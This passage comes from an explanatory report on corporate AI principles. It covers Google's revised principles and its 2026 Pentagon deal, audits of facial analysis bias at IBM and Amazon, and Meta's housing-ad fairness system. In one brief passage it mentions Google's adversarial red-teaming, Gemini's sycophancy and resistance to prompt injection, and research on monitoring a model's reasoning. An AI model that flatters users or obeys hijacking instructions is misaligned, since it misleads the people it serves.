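- *Acceptable uses*: it would work to limit harmful applications. It would consider a technology's main purpose, how unusual it was, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was offering a general tool or building something for one customer.

Google also listed four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

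- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury";
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

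A company can weigh an objective against other things it wants. Suppose Google built the bank's loan model and found a 15-point gap in approval rates between two ethnic groups. Google could release the model anyway and truthfully say it had sought to avoid unjust effects, because the objective sets no limit on the gap. The word "appropriate" gives Google similar latitude in the objectives on safety, accountability and privacy. But if a company that has promised not to build weapons signs a contract to write a missile's guidance software, anyone who sees the contract can tell that the company has broken its promise.

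But the exclusions had loopholes too. Under the one on overall harm, Google would again weigh benefits against risks. The one on surveillance relied on norms that Google did not list and that governments dispute. Even Maven, the contract that prompted the principles, was a borderline case under the weapons exclusion. Injury is not the principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in a video, but the software might "directly facilitate" injury if an officer uses it to pick targets. Google also warned on its web page for the principles that "this list may evolve".

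In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the work required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, in 2021, while the exclusions were in force. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the terms barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not directed at sensitive military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. But if an Israeli agency did use the services for the kind of surveillance Google had ruled out, Google could not, under those terms, cut it off the way Microsoft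 cut off Unit 8200.

### The advisory council and Timnit Gebru

Google's accountability objective covered its systems but did not establish who could hold the company to its principles. Two disputes soon raised that question.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council of eight people, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss hard cases under the principles, such as facial recognition. It had no power to block a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They cited her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within days.

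Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, rather than change its membership. The company said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The protesting employees argued that someone who opposed legal protection for transgender people should not advise on how AI treats them. James wrote in the Washington Post that the protesters had attacked her character instead of engaging with her views.

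The second dispute was over research. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on ethical AI and had co-written the audit that found Microsoft's gender classifier did worst on darker-skinned women. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web text they are trained on, and produce fluent writing that readers may trust too readily. Google was already using language models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it.

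Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper and how. She wrote that if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once in early December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company had accepted her resignation. According to Dean, the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless.

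The two sides dispute whether she resigned or was fired, but they agree that Google's managers could decide whether its researchers published criticism of technology the company sold, and that she could not find out who had judged the paper. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some employees to doubt their place at Google. In February 2021 the company fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. Google then promised changes to how it reviewed research and handled departures.

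### What changed in February 2025

Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* still included the 2018 objectives. On 4 February 2025 the company replaced them with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the 2018 text with the new *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | The same test in almost the same words |
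| Bias | Seek to avoid unjust effects, with a list of sensitive characteristics | "Avoid unfair bias", with no list |
| Safety | Caution, testing and monitoring after release | Testing, monitoring and safeguards, plus research on safety and security |
| Oversight | Human direction and control; feedback, explanations and appeal | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
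| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Harmful uses | Four factors to consider | No equivalent |
| Weapons | Excluded | No mention |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Excluded | No mention |
| New in 2025 | | Economic progress, rapid iteration, intellectual property, tools for others to build on |

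Most press coverage was about weapons, but the 2025 revision also weakened Google's commitments to ordinary users. The 2018 principles promised relevant explanations and a chance to appeal, which a person refused a loan by a Google system, for example, could have cited. The 2025 text offers only "feedback mechanisms", which do not oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. It still mentions human rights, but as something Google's oversight should align with rather than as grounds for refusing a project. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies, had recorded no change to the new text by October 2026.

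### Google's reasons and the objections

Google explained the revision in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The company said that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, that international bodies and democratic governments had published their own frameworks since 2018, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those values should build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

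This is a serious argument. A list of banned applications is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than it was to a specialised video tool, because a model that summarises hospital notes can also summarise intelligence reports. Voters and courts can hold an elected government to account for how it uses force, but they have no such power over a software company's ethics committee. If careful companies refuse defence work, less careful ones may take it, or democracies may fall behind states that place no limits on their armies. Hassabis told staff in January 2026 that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to a Claw Times account of a recording.

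None of this explains why Google had to remove the surveillance exclusion. A democracy can defend itself without surveillance that violates accepted norms, and the 2018 principles already allowed a good deal of military work.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch argued that AI can make it harder to establish who is responsible for decisions on the battlefield, and that Google's ability to drop its limits on its own showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The second objection holds even if Google's reasons were good, because a future management could change the principles again for bad reasons.

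The most detailed criticism from inside the company came from Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the 2026 Pentagon contract. Hassabis had maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that Google still weighed benefits against harms. Turner replies in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that such weighing is not a principle, because the point of a principle is to commit in advance, before the benefits of breaking it look attractive. Hassabis was right that the weighing was not new, but when Google promised it in 2018, the company also named some things it would refuse to do whatever the benefits, and Hassabis later helped to remove those limits.

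Turner also disputes that working with democracies means accepting their terms. He argues that even someone who believes the United States needs military AI to deter China can want Google to supply it under a contract that rules out particular uses. He drafted 25 pages of such terms, which would have allowed missile defence, for example, but not targeting without human control. At Hassabis's request, the proposal went to two senior policy staff, but Google signed its deal before they had evaluated it.

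### How Google reviews its AI

Without the exclusions, the principles depend more on the people who apply them. Google has reported on how it applies them every year since 2019, and it is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls the principles "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions.

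Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes several layers of governance for new versions of Gemini, the company's main AI model. Researchers first identify risks, and policy staff write rules on matters such as child safety and medical information. Testers then try to make the model break those rules. Engineers retrain it or add filters to block harmful outputs. A forum at Google DeepMind decides whether to approve the release, and other reviewers examine the products built on the model. After launch, employees and automated systems monitor for misuse.

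A separate body, the AGI Futures Council, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Its members are senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, unlike those of the 2019 council, who came from outside the company.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members pose as malicious users, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Gemini 3. For the most severe risks, such as cyberattacks, Google sets capability thresholds beyond which a model could be dangerous without extra protection. In 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation of users.

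Of the seven principles that recur across the field, Google's report gives the most information on safety and security, but even there it counts tests without giving their results. Google writes that Gemini 3 became less sycophantic and better at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), but gives no figures in the report. Readers can't tell how many of the 350 exercises found a serious fault, or whether any delayed a launch. Microsoft likewise counts its sensitive-use reviews without giving their results.

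Google's report cites a public benchmark for accuracy, the FACTS Leaderboard, which tests whether models answer factual questions correctly, but omits Gemini's score. On privacy, it describes controls such as letting users choose whether to connect their personal data to Gemini. It lists review forums for accountability but gives no count of what they rejected. Interpretability comes up mainly in planned research on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The report includes no fairness test, a surprising omission given that Google's photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas. The closest passage describes eye screening for Aboriginal communities in rural Australia, which concerns access to care rather than whether the model works equally well for everyone.

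The report also does not mention military work, although Gemini was already powering GenAI.mil, a service the Pentagon launched in December 2025, according to The Next Web.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Google's ethics review stopped one military project in early 2026. On 11 February, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its submission had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's republished version of the story, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google could therefore still turn down a weapons-related project without a published ban, but outsiders learned of the ethical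 grounds only through leaked records.

By April Google was negotiating a larger contract, to supply Gemini for classified work, and about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. They argued that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on a classified network. They also asked the company to disclose its current defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg reported on the letter on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

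The full contract is secret, but press accounts of its terms largely agree. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties state that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google has no veto over lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract had appeared to give some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance and that Google's gave none.

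Google publicly defended the deal, saying it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also had reason to fear refusing, because the Pentagon had labelled its rival Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products after Anthropic insisted on limits. On 1 May the department, by then calling itself the War Department, announced similar agreements with eight companies, including Google.

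The 2018 principles might not have forbidden this deal. Injury is not Gemini's principal purpose, and Google had always treated general-purpose tools more leniently than custom ones. The deal poses a bigger problem for the test that Google kept, which is whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. To apply that test, reviewers need to know what the customer will do, as they did with the drone contest. Turner points out that they can't know this when a contract allows any lawful use on a secret network. Google told the BBC in October that it reviews its government contracts against its AI principles, but it did not explain how it weighs uses that it can't see.

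Staff had far less influence than in 2018. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but the contract remained in force. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they had organised. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, so a refusal would no longer have kept this kind of technology from the Pentagon.

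Several people left instead. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned in June and told colleagues there had been no internal debate about the deal, according to Business Today (2026). Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left in August. He gave scientific freedom as a reason, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner found no public evidence that he left because of the contract.

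In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Breese reported in November that her challenge helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

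## IBM and Amazon: facial analysis tested by outsiders

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sold facial analysis software online to any developer with an account, so outsiders could test it, whereas Google's critics could not see what the Pentagon did with Google's models. From 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how often the software made mistakes about men and women with lighter and darker skin, which let anyone compare a company's promise of fairness with its software's error rates.

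### What the two companies promise

IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in May 2018 and still uses them. The three principles are that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that technology must be transparent and explainable. In a longer explanation, IBM accepts that nobody can fully eliminate bias and says it therefore tests its systems continually. IBM's *Responsible AI* page adds five "pillars", the properties its AI should have.

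Amazon took longer to write a list of principles, relying at first on its membership of the Partnership on AI. Its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), now defines responsible AI by eight "dimensions", each described in a phrase on its *Responsible AI* page.

| Subject | IBM's pillars | AWS's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | "Good design does not sacrifice transparency in creating a seamless experience" | "Understanding and evaluating system outputs" |
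| Fairness | "Properly calibrated, AI can assist humans in making choices more fairly" | "Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders" |
| Robustness | AI "must be secure and robust" | With veracity: "Achieving correct system outputs, even with unexpected or adversarial inputs" |
| Transparency | "the best way to promote transparency is through disclosure" | "Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices about their engagement with an AI system" |
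| Privacy | AI must "safeguard consumers' privacy and data rights" | With security: "Appropriately obtaining, using, and protecting data and models" |
| Safety | No pillar | "Preventing harmful system output and misuse" |
| Controllability | No pillar | "Having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior" |
| Governance | No pillar | "Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain, including providers and deployers" |

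IBM's sentence on fairness describes what AI can do for people but sets no duty for IBM. AWS commits to considering how a system affects different groups, but a team could do this conscientiously and still release a system that works badly for one of them. Unlike most companies, AWS does include accuracy, which it calls "veracity".

AWS also publishes guidance for engineers who build AI systems, the *Responsible AI Lens* (2025). It expands the eight dimensions to ten by separating privacy from security and veracity from robustness. In one example, about a program that writes descriptions of flats for sale, AWS suggests checking whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers and whether it reveals private details about past occupants. But AWS tells readers to treat all this as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements", whereas Microsoft's Standard is compulsory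 for Microsoft's own product teams.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that facial analysis software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, went on to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its service Face++. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined gender classification, in which software labels a face in a photograph as male or female.

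In IJB-A, a test set that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, almost 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden to build their own test set. These countries had many women in parliament, and most of their people had skin towards the lighter or darker end of the range.

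A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and include people of many shades. The scale is crude for this purpose because three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

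The researchers ran the photographs through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces each product labelled wrongly.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM could truthfully have advertised a product that was right 88% of the time, even though it got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong. The overall figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

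IBM's overall error = (0.213 × 34.7) + (0.250 × 12.0) + (0.233 × 7.1) + (0.303 × 0.3) ≈ 12.1%

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If IBM's product had kept the same error rate for each group on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been only about 5%, because almost 60% of the people in that set were lighter-skinned men. Measuring errors by skin type or gender alone would also have understated the problem. IBM's product was wrong for 22.4% of darker faces and 20.3% of women's faces, both well below its error rate for darker-skinned women.

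Poor photographs could have explained some of the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. To check this, the researchers looked only at the South African portraits, which were consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else. That is good evidence against photo quality as the main cause, although the set had fewer than 30 lighter-skinned women. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

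### The companies named first and the companies named later

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The figures are again percentages of faces labelled wrongly.

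| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three companies from the first audit had improved their overall accuracy, and their errors had fallen most for darker-skinned women. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's 2018 results were much like those of the other three companies before anyone had publicly criticised them.

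Public criticism probably sped up the improvements, but five companies are too few to prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the researchers could not tell how fast those two were improving without the criticism. The original paper contained enough detail for the first three companies to rebuild the test set, so they may also have tuned their products to portraits of this kind.

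IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. The rates differed mainly because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label had the higher score.

More varied training data seem to have helped, but collecting them raised a problem under IBM's privacy pillar. IBM built a research collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licences allowing reuse. Those people had not agreed to have their faces used in facial recognition research.

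### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, called the new results misleading. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he made two main arguments.

One objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis estimates general attributes, such as gender or whether a person is smiling. Facial recognition, which the police used, compares faces to judge whether they belong to the same person. Wood said the two relied on different technology and training data. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, agreed and complained that nearly all press coverage confused the two features.

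Wood's other argument was about the confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each possible match a score, and the customer sets the threshold, which is the lowest score to accept. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. AWS advised the police to use 99%, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) says the default was 80%. Amazon had made the same argument in July 2018 against the American Civil Liberties Union, which had compared members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches.

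Wood added that Amazon had improved Rekognition since the audit. The company had itself tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups. It had also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold.

Buolamwini replied that companies should check every product that analyses faces, and that some customers were still using older versions. She added that outsiders could not judge Amazon's test without knowing who was in it. A high confidence score also does not guarantee a correct result. Her best evidence came from a customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations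 not followed*. The office later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

Twenty-six researchers defended the auditors, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. They argued that bias in facial analysis was a reason to worry about facial recognition too, and that the ethnic groups Amazon used were a poor substitute for skin type. They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

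Amazon was right that nobody can infer Rekognition's error rate in identifying suspects from its error rate in classifying gender. Its argument about confidence thresholds is weaker, because advice in a manual doesn't protect anyone if the police ignore it, and Amazon could have made 99% the default threshold for police customers.

### The US government's test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The tests used more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people.

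A facial recognition system can make two kinds of error: a false negative, when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive, when it matches photographs of two different people. The consequences of a false positive depend on the task. In one-to-one matching, which can be used to unlock a phone, a false positive may let a stranger in. In one-to-many searching, which police can use to compare a suspect's photograph with a large collection, a false positive can lead them to an innocent person.

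False positives in one-to-one matching were typically 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. At the upper end of that range, a phone that would unlock for one stranger in 100,000 if its owner were white would unlock for one in 1,000 if its owner were Black. In one-to-many searches, Grother and colleagues found the highest false positive rates among African American women. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap between groups in these searches, so large gaps were avoidable.

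Microsoft took part in the test. Amazon did not, because its cloud-based software did not work with NIST's testing procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*. The newspaper also reported that NIST credited the MIT studies as a "cautionary tale" but suggested that the way they measured performance had confused the public. NIST thus partly agreed with Amazon about the method. Its own results supported the auditors' broader concern about facial recognition but did not show how well Rekognition performed.

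NIST has continued the programme. By 2022 the gaps between groups had narrowed, but NIST was having trouble measuring by how much and had to choose between several statistics for summarising them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now shows how each one-to-one algorithm's two error rates vary by age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. Newer results, from May 2026, for software that estimates people's ages show smaller errors and smaller gaps between groups among the latest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

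### IBM's tools for testing

When Buolamwini and Gebru began their study, none of the three companies published results on existing gender classification benchmarks in their documentation. IBM later gave developers two ways to produce and share such information.

In September 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. It calculates more than 70 measures of bias. For the bank with approval rates of 60% and 45% for two ethnic groups, one of these is the second rate divided by the first, which gives 0.75. In 2020, IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

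In August 2018, IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, documents in which a supplier describes an AI system. They modelled them on the declarations that manufacturers in other industries make when a product meets a standard. The supplier would explain what the system is for, how it was tested and on what data, how well it works for different groups, and how it resists attack. From a FactSheet for IBM's gender classifier, customers could have learned in 2017 that it failed for a third of darker-skinned women. AWS publishes similar documents called AI Service Cards.

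IBM has presented AI Fairness 360 alongside its fairness pillar and FactSheets alongside its transparency pillar. These tools are more useful than the pillars, but they depend on a company's willingness to look for bad results and publish them. The developer chooses which measure to calculate, and the supplier writes its own FactSheet. A single choice, such as the confidence threshold, can change a result greatly, as IBM's two figures for darker-skinned women, 3.5% and 17.0%, show. The MIT researchers could test the product without either tool, as long as they had good photographs and permission to use it.

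### Whether the police should use it

More accurate face recognition would prevent some wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Officers could have caught the software's mistake by watching security footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

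Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when the police scan a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. The police will get about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones, so about 91% of the alerts will be wrong. Buolamwini (2019) wrote in her testimony to the US Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, that South Wales Police in Britain had reported the same percentage of false matches from real deployments.

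In that testimony Buolamwini argued that governments can abuse facial recognition however accurate it is, and asked Congress to halt police adoption until it had passed suitable rules. She cited a report by The Intercept that IBM had used New York police footage to develop video search by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Making such a tool more accurate for darker skin would also make racial profiling easier. Brad Smith of Microsoft opposed a complete ban on government use, saying it would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect" because facial recognition can help find missing children and diagnose rare diseases.

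The companies changed their policies in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He said IBM opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or purposes inconsistent with its Principles for Trust and Transparency. CNBC reported that this business had brought in little revenue, so IBM gave up less than Amazon or Microsoft would have.

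IBM continued to work in biometrics. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a platform to match fingerprints and, later, faces for immigration officials and the police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the platform was not for mass surveillance and could not process live video. The term "general-purpose" in Krishna's letter allows that reading, although many people had understood the letter as a complete exit.

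Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition. It said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules, and did not mention error rates. Microsoft said the next day it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a federal law. Congress had passed no such law by May 2021, when Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice".

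Amazon later added a narrower version of the moratorium to its terms of service. It covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, except when they are looking for missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI had begun a project with Rekognition, which the Justice Department described as a way to find things such as weapons and nudity in images. Amazon still sells Rekognition to other customers, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* list facial recognition among its most common uses.

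## Meta: a fairness target set by a court settlement, and a responsible AI team dissolved

Public criticism probably made IBM and Microsoft improve their facial analysis sooner, but no court set a limit on the gap between groups. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had to accept such a limit for housing advertisements. It agreed on the figures with the US government under a 2022 settlement, and was still meeting them after it disbanded its responsible AI team.

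### Five pillars and a team to apply them

In June 2021 Facebook (2021) published five "pillars" of responsible AI, based largely on principles from the European Commission's expert group and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

- *Privacy and security*: the company should protect people's data, and a company-wide review should check products for privacy risks.
- *Fairness and inclusion*: products should treat everyone fairly and work equally well for all people.
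- *Robustness and safety*: AI systems should perform to a high standard and behave as intended, even under attack.
- *Transparency and control*: people should know more about when and how AI makes decisions that affect them, and what they can do about it.
- *Accountability and governance*: the company should have reliable processes for answering for its systems, and people should be able to step in where necessary.

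A dedicated Responsible AI team worked to put the pillars into practice. It built Fairness Flow, a set of tools that helped engineers check their models, and the labels the models learned from, for some kinds of statistical bias. It also advised product teams on fairness, helped design standard documents describing each model, and had begun to draft an impact assessment for AI. Most of this was unfinished. Facebook hoped to measure fairness in all its AI products "eventually", and only product teams within its AI organisation were starting to adopt fairness goals.

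The company also warned that fairness "can't simply be reduced to a number", a reasonable view that many researchers share. In January 2023, it agreed to eight numerical fairness targets under a court settlement.

### The charge against Facebook's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses whom an ad may reach, called targeting. Facebook's software then picks who in that group sees the ad, called delivery. Discrimination can happen at either step. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users by race, and in 2019 Facebook limited the targeting options for housing ads to settle a lawsuit brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups.

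Delivery was harder to fix. The software predicts which users are likely to respond to an ad and favours them. If white users have clicked on ads for a certain kind of flat more often than Black users, the software may show the next such ad mostly to white users, even when the landlord has targeted everyone in the city. Researchers demonstrated such skews in 2019 by running pairs of ads with neutral targeting. A civil rights audit of Facebook from 2018 to 2020 also covered advertising and algorithmic bias, but civil society responded mostly negatively, according to Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues' *Accountability in AI* (2021).

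The US housing department had opened a complaint in August 2018 and charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and settled the same day. It alleged that Meta fed data related to users' sex and race into its ad delivery software, and that the people who saw housing ads therefore differed by sex and race from those eligible to see them. Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. It also had to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to reduce the skew in who saw housing ads.

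### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the gap between two audiences, not the statistical measure of that name.

The first audience, the *eligible audience*, is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many ads they saw, because someone who sees more ads has more chances to see any given one. A person who saw 600 ads counts twelve times as much as a person who saw 50. The second, the *actual audience*, consists of the eligible people who saw this particular ad, and Meta measures it by counting impressions (single showings of the ad).

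The gap is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions. Suppose a landlord's ad for a flat has had 1,000 impressions.

| Group | Eligible audience | Actual audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 11% | 4 points |
| White | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

gap = ½ × (10 + 4 + 13 + 1) = 14%

Meta would have to move 140 of the 1,000 impressions from over-served groups to under-served ones to make the distributions match. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice, once in the group that loses it and once in the group that gains it.

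Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that combines census statistics on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For example, a user might have a surname shared by equal numbers of Black and white people and hardly anyone else. If the user's area is home to three in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 10,000 of its white residents, the user is three times as likely to be Black as white, which gives a 75% probability of being Black. Meta's threshold is 50%, so it would count this user as Black.

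The system collects impressions in batches, sends the surnames and postal areas to a separate tool, and gets back only totals for each group. It adds random noise to those totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person was included. A batch with 40 impressions for Black users might be added to the running count as 37 or 44. Over many batches the errors partly cancel out, so the noise matters most for ads that few people see.

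The last step is to change who sees the ad. Whenever a user reaches a space for an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the candidates, and VRS can alter a housing ad's bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

A model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user's activity and whether the ad has so far reached too few or too many people in each group. One version of the model handles sex and another handles race, and a simple vote combines their decisions. Raising the bid moves the ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and lowering it moves the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. Meta then measures the gap again and repeats the process.

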